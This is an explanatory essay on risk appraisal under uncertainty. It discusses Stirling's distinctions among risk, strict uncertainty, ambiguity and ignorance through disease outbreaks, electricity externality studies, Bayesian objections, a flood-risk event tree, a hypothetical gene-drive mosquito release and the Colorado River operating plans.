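A Bayesian could challenge the placement of the malaria question by using formal methods to draw probabilities from experts, then calculating with them. These methods give predictions that observations could refute. Stirling complains in the 2012 bioscience paper that the convenience of such methods leads people to assert that "it is always possible to obtain a probability". The assertion is true, but it does not settle the placement, because step 4 also requires somebody to test the forecasts.

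The decisive test of a gene drive may be releasing it. Stirling noticed the same difficulty in 2003 with European field trials of GM crops, because some people considered the trials themselves an unacceptable threat. The malaria question may therefore have to stay under strict uncertainty until after the decision on whether to release the drive.

### Four diseases that changed places

Leach, MacGregor and colleagues (2021) applied the four states to Ebola, Nipah virus, cholera and COVID-19 in *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*. After the first recorded Ebola outbreak in 1976, health agencies developed a routine of isolating the sick, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. They treated the disease as a risk, and international responders assumed that it was too deadly to cause a large outbreak. The epidemic of 2013–2016 began in a part of West Africa where no human cases had been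 known, and it killed a reported 11,323 people. Modellers then made the opposite mistake and predicted millions of deaths, partly because they underestimated how much villagers would change their funerals and their care of the sick.

The dispute over burials was a case of ambiguity throughout, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a safe burial. Outside teams wanted to prevent infection, while villagers believed that the dead needed proper preparation to become good ancestors, and that omitting this could bring disaster on everyone. Estimating the number of deaths was a problem of risk at some times and strict uncertainty at others, but better forecasts would not have settled the dispute over burials.

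Research can also move a problem out of the state of risk. When Nipah virus appeared in Malaysia in 1998, doctors first took it for Japanese encephalitis. Investigators then identified a new virus, linked it to bats that had infected pigs, and found no spread between people. In 2001 a different strain broke out in Bangladesh. It spread between people, and some caught it by drinking raw palm sap that bats had contaminated. An assessor in 2000 could have had good evidence about how Nipah spread and still been wrong about the next outbreak.

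Cholera is often predictable and treatable, but the outbreak of October 2010 surprised Haiti, which had not had one before. Some people blamed the climate and environment, and others a United Nations peacekeeping base. Leach and colleagues call this disagreement ambiguity, but gene sequencing settled it by tracing the outbreak to the peacekeepers. By the test in step 2, it was a dispute about facts, and so closer to strict uncertainty. Sequencing could not settle the wider argument, in which many Haitians saw cholera as a result of exploitation by foreign powers.

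British planners at first based their expectations of COVID-19 on influenza and gave contact tracing a low priority. Britain and the United States scored highest in a 2019 index of health security, but both were among the worst performers in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 vaccines were available, but nobody yet knew how long their protection would last or what the illness's long-term effects would be.

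The four cases are good evidence that a problem's place in the matrix can change, and that officials and villagers can reasonably disagree about where it belongs. They are weaker evidence that the matrix would have helped at the time, since Leach and colleagues mostly applied it afterwards.

### Who decides that knowledge is problematic

The people who write the testing rules often decide in advance which state a problem is in. RECIPES describes the case of neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. European approval procedures concentrated on acute toxicity in standard laboratory tests. In the early 1990s French beekeepers warned of harm to bees, and much of the damage turned out to come from doses too low to kill them directly, whose effects the procedures did not routinely look for. Regulators had been treating the danger to bees as a measured risk when their list of outcomes was incomplete.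 The EU restricted three of the chemicals in 2013 and tightened the restrictions in 2018, after beekeepers, academics and campaigners had pressed regulators to consider a wider range of evidence.

Guidance on uncertainty can have a similar effect. According to RECIPES, the European Food Safety Authority's approach suits cases where all the uncertainty can be quantified, while the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's approach also allows for uncertainty that can't be. An assessor who uses the first approach has little opportunity to conclude that no probability is available.

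RECIPES rejects a fixed threshold for calling knowledge inadequate, because a new kind of harm may not fit any existing definition. It recommends that officials judge case by case and document minority views and the reasoning behind expert judgements. This gives officials wide discretion, and some stakeholders fear that they will use it haphazardly. A written record would at least let a minister see whether knowledge was called "problematic" because of a rival model or only because of a dislike of the product.

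In *Review of “The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal,” by Andrew Stirling* (2003), the German risk sociologist Ortwin Renn found Stirling's main argument convincing and useful to risk managers. But he thought the paper's closing list of questions about radioactive waste "could have been more specific and operational". He also called some of Stirling's judgements about nuclear waste debatable, though he did not think they affected the argument. Renn had recently worked with Stirling on the EU project behind the 2004 screening model.

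Even so, Renn read the matrix differently from Stirling. He wrote that risk assessment is partly valid under strict uncertainty, whereas Stirling's paper calls its techniques inapplicable there. He also summarised ambiguity as a state in which "the extent of damage is not clear". That would include damage nobody has measured yet, which is a gap in the facts, not a dispute about values. If a close colleague of Stirling's can read ambiguity this way, officials probably will too, so asking them who disagrees is safer than asking whether the outcomes are clear.

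### Recognising ignorance before a surprise

People can sometimes tell that their list of outcomes probably has gaps without knowing what is missing. Anyone who read the test procedures for neonicotinoids could have seen which effects the tests left out. The gap was harder to see with CFCs, because no one had yet connected refrigerators with the ozone layer.

Renn and colleagues tried to screen for such cases using properties of chemicals that can be assessed without knowing the harm. Their first filter grades how far a chemical travels before breaking down and how long it lasts, each as low, medium or high. It stops the chemical if one grade is high and the other is at least medium. A second filter applies the same rule to how long the chemical lasts and how readily it collects in fat.

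The two filters stopped all 44 of the tested chemicals that international agreements on ozone, climate and persistent pollutants cover. They stopped none of the 35 tested chemicals that American industry produces in large volumes, though they marked five of those for closer examination. Scientists can calculate how long a gas lasts and how far it travels without knowing about the ozone layer, so this kind of screening could have raised an alarm about CFCs before anyone understood the harm.

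Renn and colleagues tested the filters on the same 79 chemicals they had used to set the boundaries between low, medium and high. The result therefore shows that suitable boundaries exist for those chemicals, but not that they would catch the next surprise. The filters are also designed for pollution on a global scale, so they would not be expected to catch a drug like diethylstilbestrol, which doctors gave to pregnant women and which had unforeseen effects on their children.

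Signs like these indicate how much ignorance to expect, and almost every new technology has a few. An assessor can use them to compare products, but can rarely answer step 3 with a confident yes.

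## What probabilistic risk assessment needs in order to work

An assessor who has classified a question as one of risk can start to calculate. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for power stations and chemical plants, and the arithmetic for a single house is easy enough to do by hand. Finding inputs good enough to justify the calculation is the hard part.

### A worked event tree

Stirling and colleagues describe an idealised assessment in which people first agree on what they want to protect and choose something measurable to stand for it. The assessor then calculates the risks and later compares the predictions with what happened. For example, the owner of the riverside house might want to protect the building and measure harm by the repair bill.

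An event tree begins with one event and splits into branches wherever something can work or fail. For example, a river might reach a house once in fifty years on average, a yearly probability of 0.02. A barrier across the cellar door fails in one flood out of ten. If it does, an electric pump takes over, and the pump fails one time in five. The assessor multiplies the probabilities along each path, multiplies the result by the repair bill for that path, and adds the totals for all the paths.

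| Path | Yearly probability | Repair bill | Probability × bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river does not reach the house | 0.98 | £0 | £0 |
| Flood, and the barrier holds | 0.018 | £500 | £9 |
| Flood, the barrier fails, the pump works | 0.0016 | £5,000 | £8 |
| Flood, the barrier and the pump both fail | 0.0004 | £40,000 | £16 |
| **Total** | 1 | | **£33** |

The £33 is an average over many years or many similar houses, so the owner will never receive a bill for that amount, but it helps in comparing precautions. A pump that never failed would cut the total by £14 a year, and a barrier that never failed would cut it by £23. If they cost the same, the owner should buy the barrier.

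Each probability in the tree must take account of the events that come before it. The pump's maker may have correctly found that it fails one time in five when tested in a dry workshop with the power on. But if a flooded cellar always loses its electricity, the pump fails every time anyone needs it, and the total rises from £33 to £89.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem on a larger scale. According to Stirling, regulators' models implied that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. Counting one such release at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, he puts the actual rate at worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because a worldwide average mixes reactors of very different designs and because the same earthquake and tsunami led to all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting accidents instead of reactors halves his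 rate to once in 8,000 reactor-years, which is still 125 times the modelled figure. At Fukushima the earthquake cut the grid supply and the tsunami flooded the backup generators, much as the flood in the cellar disables the pump.

### When an input fails

The £33 covers only the paths in the tree. If the sewer can back up through the cellar drain and nobody has thought of it, the total is too low, and the owner can't discover this by checking the sums. This is what Stirling calls ignorance. Adding a branch labelled "anything else" helps little, because the assessor could guess its probability but would have no repair bill to multiply it by.

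The calculation also needs probabilities that somebody can justify. Suppose a second hydrologist, whose model fits the records equally well, expects a flood one year in ten. Every flood path becomes five times as likely and the total rises to £165. The owner now faces strict uncertainty, because both totals are correctly calculated and there is no good reason to prefer either.

Finally, adding up harms requires a common scale. Suppose the barrier keeps the river out of the cellar by sending it across a neighbour's vegetable garden. Somebody has to decide how many pounds the flooded garden is worth. Assessors call the rule that turns a predicted change into an amount of loss a "loss function". If the owner and the neighbour write different rules, they will reach different totals even when they agree on every probability, which is a case of what Stirling calls ambiguity.

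### Sixty-three studies of electricity

Stirling's best-known evidence that these requirements fail in practice is a set of 63 studies that put a price on the damage electricity generation does to health and the environment. In his Nature article, Stirling calls this one of the most mature fields for such comparisons. He notes that many of the studies gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none, but argues that together they could support "almost any ranking order of technologies".

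*Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation* (Sundqvist and Soderholm, 2002) gives figures for what is apparently the same set of studies. Some researchers priced several technologies, so the 63 studies yielded 175 estimates. The table converts them to 1998 US dollars per megawatt hour. For comparison, the cheapest new power stations at that time cost $25 to $70 per megawatt hour to build and run.

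| Technology | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 36 | 0.04 | 63.80 | 677.20 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.30 | 91.10 | 399.30 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.03 | 26.20 | 132.20 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.003 | 8.10 | 644.50 |
| Hydropower | 16 | 0 | 3.20 | 262.60 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 3.20 | 8.80 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 7.60 | 22.00 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 26.80 | 220.90 |

These numbers support Stirling's claim about rankings. All eight ranges include every value from $0.30 to $8.80, so choosing a value for each technology within that band can produce any of the 40,320 possible rankings.

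But ranking coal as cleaner than wind in this way means taking a low figure for coal from one study and a high figure for wind from another, although the two studies rest on different assumptions. Comparisons within a study are much more consistent. Ten entries in Sundqvist and Soderholm's overview price both coal and wind power for the same country, and in nine of them the lowest figure for coal is above the highest figure for wind. Four of the ten come from a single European Commission project, ExternE, so they are not independent, but a minister would still have found very little support in these entries for favouring coal over wind.

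For nuclear power, however, a minister could have found respectable support for ranking it as either more or less damaging than fossil fuels such as coal. In 1988, Hohmeyer put its damage in Germany at $72 to $149 per megawatt hour, well above his figure for fossil fuels. A few years later, Friedrich and his co-authors, also writing about Germany, put it at $0.30 to $5.60, mostly below their figure for coal.

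### How much of the spread is real

Some of these differences are to be expected, because a coal plant beside a city harms more people than one in a desert, and old plants are dirtier than new ones. Sovacool, Kim and Yang (2021), in *The hidden costs of energy and mobility*, note that American power stations have cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 92 per cent since 1990. An estimate from 1990 and a recent one could therefore differ and both be right.

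Location can't explain the disagreement over German reactors, though. Hohmeyer counted the depletion of uranium and the cost of publicly funded research as damage, which together made up more than 80 per cent of his lower estimate for nuclear power. Without them, that estimate falls from $72 to less than $15. Sundqvist and Soderholm disagree with him about framing, the choice of what to count. They doubt that depletion belongs in the sum, since the prices of most such resources had fallen over time.

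They give several other examples in which the method changes the answer:

- ExternE's researchers at first put a value on each death from air pollution, and later on each year of life lost. The change cut their values for these deaths by up to a hundred times.
- Their average figures for climate damage ran from $5.50 to $125 per megawatt hour.
- The California Energy Commission priced the same pollutants in the same districts by two methods. In San Diego, a pound of reactive organic gases cost 7 cents when the commission priced the harm, and $11.51 when it priced the equipment needed to prevent the emission.

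Estimates of total damage can vary widely even for the same power stations. The European Environment Agency's *EN35 External costs of electricity production* puts the damage from electricity in 25 European countries in 2003 at between 0.7 per cent and more than 2 per cent of their combined economic output. The result depends on the price the analyst attaches to each unit of pollution.

*Electricity externality studies*, a thesis on why the estimates differ, statistically tests the usual explanation that most of the differences come from the plants' locations. The test did not support this explanation, while the choice of valuation method did make a difference. With so few studies, failing to find an effect of location is weak evidence that there is none. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the spread is real and how much is due to framing, but the examples suggest that framing accounts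 for a lot of it. Most of the examples also concern what to count and how to value it, so they are better evidence of ambiguity than of strict uncertainty.

Further research has not narrowed the ranges. Sovacool and his co-authors collected 288 priced estimates from 83 studies, some of which may also be in the older set. Their figures for coal run from $0.19 to $1,579 per megawatt hour. The medians, however, are $81 for coal, $66 for oil and $29 for gas, against about $4 for nuclear power and $2 for wind. By the mean, nuclear power looks worse than gas, because a few very high estimates raise its average to $56.

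Stirling is right that these studies can't supply one correct cost for each technology. His claim about rankings holds for nuclear power and gas, whose order changes even with the choice of average, but it is too strong for coal and wind. Sundqvist and Soderholm report that coal and oil still had the highest costs, and wind, solar and hydropower the lowest, after statistical adjustment for the valuation method, national income and how much of the fuel cycle each study covered.

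### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians object to Stirling's treatment of the other input, probability. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage argued that a consistent person always has probabilities, for unique events as well as for dice throws. On this view, strict uncertainty is not a separate state, because people can always calculate with their probabilities, even though they have more evidence for some than for others.

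De Finetti's argument uses bets. One ticket pays £100 if a house owner's cellar floods next year, and another pays £100 if it does not. The owner names a price for each and agrees to buy or sell at that price. If the prices are £10 and £95, a bookmaker can sell the owner both tickets for £105. Exactly one of them pays £100, so the owner loses £5 whether or not the cellar floods. If the prices are £10 and £85, the bookmaker can buy both for £95, and the owner again loses £5. The owner avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to £100, just as the probabilities of flood and no flood must add up to one. Other combinations of bets enforce the remaining rules of probability in the same way.

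Savage reached a similar result in 1954 without imagining a bookmaker. He listed conditions that a reasonable person's choices should meet, for example that anyone who prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, should prefer the first to the third. He then proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and a single scale of value. People who prefer Ellsberg's known urn whichever colour they bet on violate the conditions. Savage's followers regard this as a mistake that people should correct, while critics think it shows that the conditions are too strict.

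The objection is most persuasive for decisions that people can't avoid. Suppose an insurer offers to pay £10,000 after a flood for a premium of £200 a year. An owner who cares only about average gains and losses, and turns the offer down, is acting as if the yearly chance of a flood were below 2 per cent. A regulator who licenses a chemical is also acting on some view of how likely harm is. If the regulator refuses to state that probability, it still affects the decision, but other people can't check it.

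Using words instead of numerical probabilities is also unsafe, because it can hide disagreement. One expert may call a one-in-a-hundred chance "negligible" while another reserves the word for one in a million, so they will appear to agree when both use it. Stirling and colleagues accept that formal questioning could expose such differences among members of the public as well as experts, but they knew of no attempt to use it with the public.

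### Asking experts for probabilities

When there are too few past cases to estimate a probability from, assessors ask experts, a practice called expert elicitation. *Tools for risk assessment under uncertainty* (2018), a review by the New Zealand research institute NIWA, gives guidance on this and covers the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The organiser first turns the problem into a question with a checkable answer, such as how many homes on a given street will flood in the next ten years. Each expert then privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest, a best estimate, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true figure lies within that range. The experts see one another's answers, discuss their reasons and answer again in private. The organiser then combines the results.

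Experts answer privately because people in a meeting tend to follow whoever speaks first or holds the highest rank. Asking for the extremes before the best estimate discourages experts from settling on one number and barely moving from it. NIWA warns that such biases can make expert probabilities less valid.

Organisers can also test experts on questions to which the organisers already know the answers. An expert who claims to be 90 per cent sure of each range is overconfident if only half of the ranges contain the true value. It is harder to test experts on the question being assessed. A hydrologist with an excellent record on ordinary winter floods may still be wrong about a once-in-a-century flood on a river that developers have altered.

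### What de Finetti's remark supports

Stirling borrows de Finetti's remark that probabilities "do not exist", but de Finetti meant this to apply to every probability, so it can't set strict uncertainty apart. Stirling and colleagues add the words "in objective terms", and with that qualification the remark supports one of Stirling's main complaints. If no probability is objective, a committee can't present its own figure as the one that science requires. De Finetti would still have expected the committee to state its probabilities.

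His theory explains why people agree about pipes and not about floods, which is more useful to Stirling than the quotation. Suppose one insurer expects pipes to burst in 1 per cent of houses each year and another expects 10 per cent, and each holds that opinion about as firmly as if it came from observing 100 houses. They then see records for 10,000 similar houses, 200 of which had a burst pipe. If both revise their opinions by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, their estimates become 1.99 and 2.08 per cent, so their starting opinions now make little difference.

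The two flood models give yearly chances of 2 and 10 per cent. The owner thinks each model is equally likely to be right, and so puts the chance of a flood each year at 6 per cent. The neighbour is 90 per cent sure of the more pessimistic model and puts it at 9.2 per cent. After ten years without a flood, the owner uses Bayes's rule to lower this estimate to 4.4 per cent, and the neighbour does the same and reaches 8.3 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates are slightly further apart than when they began.

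A Bayesian can therefore distinguish risk from strict uncertainty without giving up probabilities, by asking whether the evidence overwhelms people's starting opinions, as it does under risk. This is close to Knight's point about pooling similar cases, and it gives Stirling a firmer basis for his distinction than the claim that some probabilities don't exist.

### Several reasonable sets of probabilities

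The betting argument requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but many different sets of probabilities meet that requirement. Someone who gives a flood a 2 per cent chance and no flood 98 per cent avoids bets that would guarantee a loss, and so does someone who says 10 and 90. De Finetti and Savage were also describing one person's choices, while a regulator acts for many people who may reasonably hold different opinions. Even if each of them has a set of probabilities, it does not follow that the public as a whole has one.

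In the bioscience paper, Stirling writes that under strict uncertainty, calculation can "only serve, not drive, assessments". He adds that quantitative methods can still be powerful tools when their users acknowledge that the methods are subjective. Many Bayesians could accept this. The remaining disagreement is whether the regulator should end up with one number. A Bayesian would give each flood model a weight, publish the weights and calculate with the weighted average. The objection is that weighting the models equally gives 6 per cent, which neither hydrologist believes, and that people can dispute the weights as easily as they disputed the models.

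Imprecise probability, a middle position, replaces a single probability with a set of probabilities or with a lower and an upper limit. De Finetti assumed that a person must name one price at which they would either buy or sell. Without that assumption, the owner could offer up to £2 for the flood ticket, demand at least £10 to sell one, and refuse to trade in between. No combination of bets at those prices guarantees the owner a loss, so a person can avoid the bookmaker's trap without a single probability.

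With limits of 2 and 10 per cent, the event tree gives an expected yearly loss of between £33 and £165. Suppose a builder offers to make the cellar completely floodproof. The work is worth buying under both models at £20 a year and under neither at £300. The hydrologists' disagreement matters only if the price falls between the two losses, such as £100, because the work is then worth buying under one model but not the other. The owner would then need another way to choose, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Using an average of 6 per cent would have hidden the disagreement, because the expected loss would be £99 and the £100 offer would look like a near tie.

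People can argue about the limits of an imprecise probability just as they argue about a single number. An assessor who tries to be completely neutral, by allowing every probability from zero to one, however firmly held, will never learn anything, because some of the permitted opinions are held too firmly for any evidence to change them. Imprecise methods are also less common in practice. Kutej and Rass found that probabilistic methods still predominate in risk management, and left imprecise probability out of their main classification because they were focusing on commonly used methods.

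NIWA differs from Stirling on when to use probabilities. It accepts experts' subjective probabilities for most complex problems, including some where past data are scarce. It uses other methods when experts can't rank the possible futures by likelihood or can't agree on how the system works. The two hydrologists are a borderline case by that standard, because they agree that a flood next year is less likely than not but disagree about how the river behaves.

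### How Europe's food regulator handles it

The European Food Safety Authority has had to turn these arguments into instructions for its staff. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the reasoning. Assessors must look for sources of uncertainty in every part of their work. They should then quantify the combined effect of as many as possible and describe the rest in words.

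The authority prefers numbers for much the same reasons as the Bayesians. Verbal descriptions are vague, and they can carry value judgements that assessors should not be making. When assessors call a danger "negligible", for instance, they are partly telling the public not to worry about it. Every panel tested a draft of the guidance for a year, and some people objected to its reliance on expert judgement. The authority's scientific committee kept the requirement but lets assessors choose their methods. The options include expert elicitation, interval analysis, imprecise probabilities and probability bounds analysis, which carries upper and lower limits through a calculation.

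The guidance's view of probability matches de Finetti's. It treats uncertainty as personal to the assessors at the time of their work, with no single "true" uncertainty to discover. It also states that subjective probability can measure uncertainty about any well-defined question. RECIPES described this approach as one for fully quantifiable uncertainty, which is a little unfair because the guidance also covers what assessors should do when they can't give a number.

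When assessors cannot quantify an uncertainty, their result is conditional on an assumption about it. Suppose a panel finds a 5 per cent chance that some children eat more of a food additive than is safe, but cannot estimate whether the additive becomes more harmful in combination with another chemical. It would report a 5 per cent chance assuming the two do not interact, and say that it does not know how likely that assumption is to be true. Benford and colleagues accept that assessors cannot include unknown unknowns even in this form.

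This meets several of Stirling's demands, because the panel states its assumptions and admits that its figure is a judgement. But the panel still gives one combined answer, so a figure of 5 per cent may hide the fact that one member would defend 1 per cent and another 20. The guidance also requires a well-defined question, so someone has to decide beforehand that the question is about children's health and not about whether the food needs the additive.

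## Choosing among options when outcomes are known but probabilities are not

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to release engineered mosquitoes that might reduce malaria. It can release them across the country now, release them in stages starting with one region, or hold them back. In the good case, malaria falls and stays low. In the bad case, the parasite adapts after a few years, and the disease returns among people who have lost their immunity. Everyone agrees to judge the options by the number of malaria cases, but the ministry faces strict uncertainty because it has no sound basis for assigning a probability to the bad case.

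The invented figures below show thousands of cases prevented over ten years. A minus sign means extra cases.

| Option | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −100 |
| Staged release | 70 | −40 |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |

A staged release prevents fewer cases because most regions have to wait, but the ministry can stop if malaria starts to return. Holding back still prevents a few cases if the mosquitoes work, because the ministry can release them later, after other countries have tried them.

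Stirling's methods for strict uncertainty can help the ministry's advisers check these figures, find out which disagreements matter, and choose when a disagreement remains.

### Interval analysis

The figure of 100,000 cases prevented comes from multiplying three numbers. A million people live in the affected regions, about 20 in every 100 would catch malaria without the release, and the released mosquitoes would halve that. In interval analysis, the advisers replace each number they doubt with a range. If between 15 and 25 people in every 100 would catch malaria, and the mosquitoes would prevent 40 to 60 per cent of those cases, an immediate release prevents between 60,000 and 150,000 cases.

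Advisers can also enter probabilities as ranges, as with the two flood models. *A risk-based decision framework for policy analysis of societal pandemic effects* describes a pandemic model in which a range such as "between 30% and 50%" covers the differing views of an expert panel.

Comparing the ranges of two options can mislead when both depend on the same uncertain number. Suppose a staged release always prevents 70 per cent as many cases as an immediate one. In the good case, immediate release then always prevents more cases than staging, by between 18,000 and 45,000, because a high malaria rate raises both figures together. However, the range for staging is 42,000 to 105,000, which overlaps the range for immediate release, so advisers who compared only the ranges might wrongly conclude that either option could prevent more.

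If the final range is too wide to be useful, the advisers need to know which input to study further. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers*, consider how to find this out when the inputs are not single numbers. In the mosquito example, fixing the malaria rate at 20 in 100 narrows the final range to between 80,000 and 120,000 cases, while fixing the mosquitoes' effect at 50 per cent narrows it to between 75,000 and 125,000, so better data on malaria would help slightly more. If the advisers were overconfident and made their input ranges too narrow, the final range will also be too narrow.

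### Scenarios

A scenario is an account of how events could unfold and why. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, which concerns a swarm of robots for a public cloakroom, explains how to produce a set of scenarios. Organisers ask people with a stake in the technology to identify possible problems and turn these into a range of plausible futures. The participants then work out what each future would mean for developers, users and others, and suggest responses.

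A nurse in such a group might point out that clinics close when malaria falls, so if the disease came back, there would be fewer people to treat it. This makes the bad case worse, but it also suggests a new option of keeping the clinics open during the release. The advisers would not have found that option by putting ranges on their existing figures.

Scenarios can mislead because a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely. A group may also write several scenarios about the same worry. If they are all about the parasite, the group may not consider what happens if the money for breeding mosquitoes runs out.

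### Sensitivity testing and thresholds

Sensitivity testing is the most common method where analysts cannot assign probabilities, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy. *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* also describes threshold analysis, which finds the value at which a decision would change.

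Let *p* be the probability of the bad case. The expected number of cases prevented, in thousands, is:

- Release now: 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*
- Staged release: 70(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 70 − 110*p*
- Hold back: 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*

Immediate release and staging give the same result when *p*, the chance of the bad case, is 1/3. Staging and holding back give the same result when *p* is 0.6. The advisers can therefore tell the minister to release now if *p* is below 1/3, stage the release if it is between 1/3 and 0.6, and hold back if it is higher.

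This advice includes no probability for the bad case, so advisers can agree on it even if they disagree about whether probabilities always exist. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, similarly suggest that scientists who cannot give the probability of a climate outcome may still be able to say whether the probability is below, for example, half a per cent.

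If one expert puts *p* at 0.4 and another at 0.55, they don't need to agree on a figure, because staging is best at both values. A range of 0.3 to 0.5 rules out holding back but doesn't settle the choice between immediate release and staging. On average, immediate release prevents 3,000 more cases than staging if *p* is 0.3, while staging prevents 15,000 more if *p* is 0.5.

The thresholds depend on the figures in the table. If staging prevented 50,000 cases in the good outcome instead of 70,000, it would be the best option only when *p* was between about 0.45 and 0.5. Advisers who change one figure at a time may also miss the effect of two being wrong together. In the calculation, 100,000 prevented cases cancel out 100,000 extra ones. A minister who thinks causing malaria is worse than failing to prevent it might reject that.

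*A multi-stakeholder survey on communicating cost-effectiveness uncertainties to stakeholders* covered users of American reports that assess whether drugs are worth their price. Respondents wanted less emphasis on thresholds and single estimates, and more on testing the assumptions.

### Decision rules

When the experts' range includes a threshold, the ministry needs another way to choose. Under maximax, it chooses the option with the best possible result, which is to release now. Under maximin, it chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, which is to hold back.

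The third rule, minimax regret, comes from Leonard Savage, whose theorem Bayesians cite to argue for always using probabilities. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best one in hindsight. The ministry works out each option's regret in each case, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staging.

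| Option | Regret in the good case | Regret in the bad case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 30 | 40 | **40** |
| Hold back | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Maximin and maximax ignore most of the payoff table. The ministry would still hold back under maximin if the other two options risked only 1,000 extra cases, and it would still release now under maximax even if doing so risked ten million.

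The ministry could instead treat all the cases as equally likely. This also leads to staging, but the result depends on how the cases are divided. If an adviser splits the bad case into an early and a late return of malaria, with the same payoffs, two of the three cases are bad. *p* then rises to 2/3 and the ministry should hold back, even though there is no new evidence about malaria.

In climate policy, the choice of decision rule can shift the recommended date for reaching zero carbon dioxide emissions by decades. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models from published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model, then tested every policy in every model. Minimax regret led to a policy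 that reaches zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that resulted from treating the models as equally likely. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret as emitting that much too little.

### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to compare options in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without requiring analysts to say how likely any future is. Analysts set a standard for acceptable performance and count the futures in which each option meets it. They then look for the conditions that make each option fail.

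The current rules for running Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, expire in 2026, and the US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach to compare possible replacements. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that scientists expect the river to get drier but do not agree on how to assign probabilities to its future flow.

In *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation tested each option against 400 sequences of river flow. One standard was that Lake Powell should never fall below 3,500 feet above sea level, just above the level its dam needs to generate electricity. An algorithm then searched for the average flow that best separated the sequences in which an option succeeded from those in which it failed. The table gives results, with flows and cuts in millions of acre-feet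 a year. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.

| Option | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, 2027–2039 | Average flow at which it would probably fail, 2027–2036 | Largest planned cut in water deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 4% | 19.6 or less | 0.6 |
| Basic coordination | 19% | 11.9 or less | 1.48 |
| Supply driven | 35% | 12.5 or less | 2.1 |
| Preferred alternative | 58% | 10.1 or less | 3.6 |
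| Enhanced coordination | 81% | 9.3 or less | 3.0 |
| Maximum operational flexibility | 94% | 8.1 or less | 4.0 |

The percentages and the flows rank the options slightly differently, but the flows are approximate and cover a shorter period.

The river's flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, its driest ten years on record, and the bureau estimates that 2017 to 2026 will average about 11.5. In another decade like that, basic coordination and the supply-driven option would both probably fail. The preferred alternative would probably fail only in a decade about 15 per cent drier than the record.

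The bureau wanted to limit cuts to water users as well as protect Lake Powell, so its preferred alternative was not the one that protected the lake in the most futures. In a repeat of the driest decade, the preferred alternative would make smaller average cuts than the two options that protect the lake better. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the decision on 21 August, weeks after both lakes had hit record lows. The decision set up a ten-year framework, with detailed rules for only the first two years.

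The bureau says that earlier plans protected poorly against the drought partly because they relied on probabilities. This supports Stirling's complaint about false precision, but it is the bureau's own explanation, and the new approach has not yet been tested in a dry decade.

### Why choose one rule over another?

Anyone who uses a decision rule needs to defend the attitude to good and bad outcomes that it reflects. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximax and maximin that splits the weight between each option's best and worst results. In the mosquito example, giving the worst result a weight of 0.4 produces the same totals as giving the bad case a probability of 0.4, and maximin gives the same answer as being certain of the bad case. A Bayesian could therefore reasonably ask why the ministry does not just state a probability.

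One reply is that a minister can publicly defend an attitude as a choice, whereas a probability in an expert report looks like a finding about mosquitoes. Stirling wants advisers to present the rules conditionally. They could say that a minister who most wants to avoid the worst result should hold back, and one who most wants to avoid missing a large opportunity should stage the release.

Advisers can also check whether a milder attitude changes the answer. In the study by Rennels and colleagues, the policy with the lowest average regret reached zero emissions in 2050, as did the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This is weaker support than it seems, because an average still gives every model equal weight. In the mosquito example, the option with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest average payoff. The gap of nearly thirty years between the two climate policies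 may therefore be due as much to how the study measured regret, or to which policies it compared, as to attitude.

### Adding an option nobody wants

Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the others, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose a consultant proposes a crash programme that would prevent 180,000 cases in the good case and cause 500,000 extra ones in the bad case. Its largest regret is 500 (in thousands of cases), so the ministry rejects it. But the best possible result in the good case is now 180, which raises the regret there to 80 for immediate release and 110 for staging. The largest regret is now 100 for immediate release, 110 for staging and 170 for holding back, so the ministry switches from staging to immediate release.

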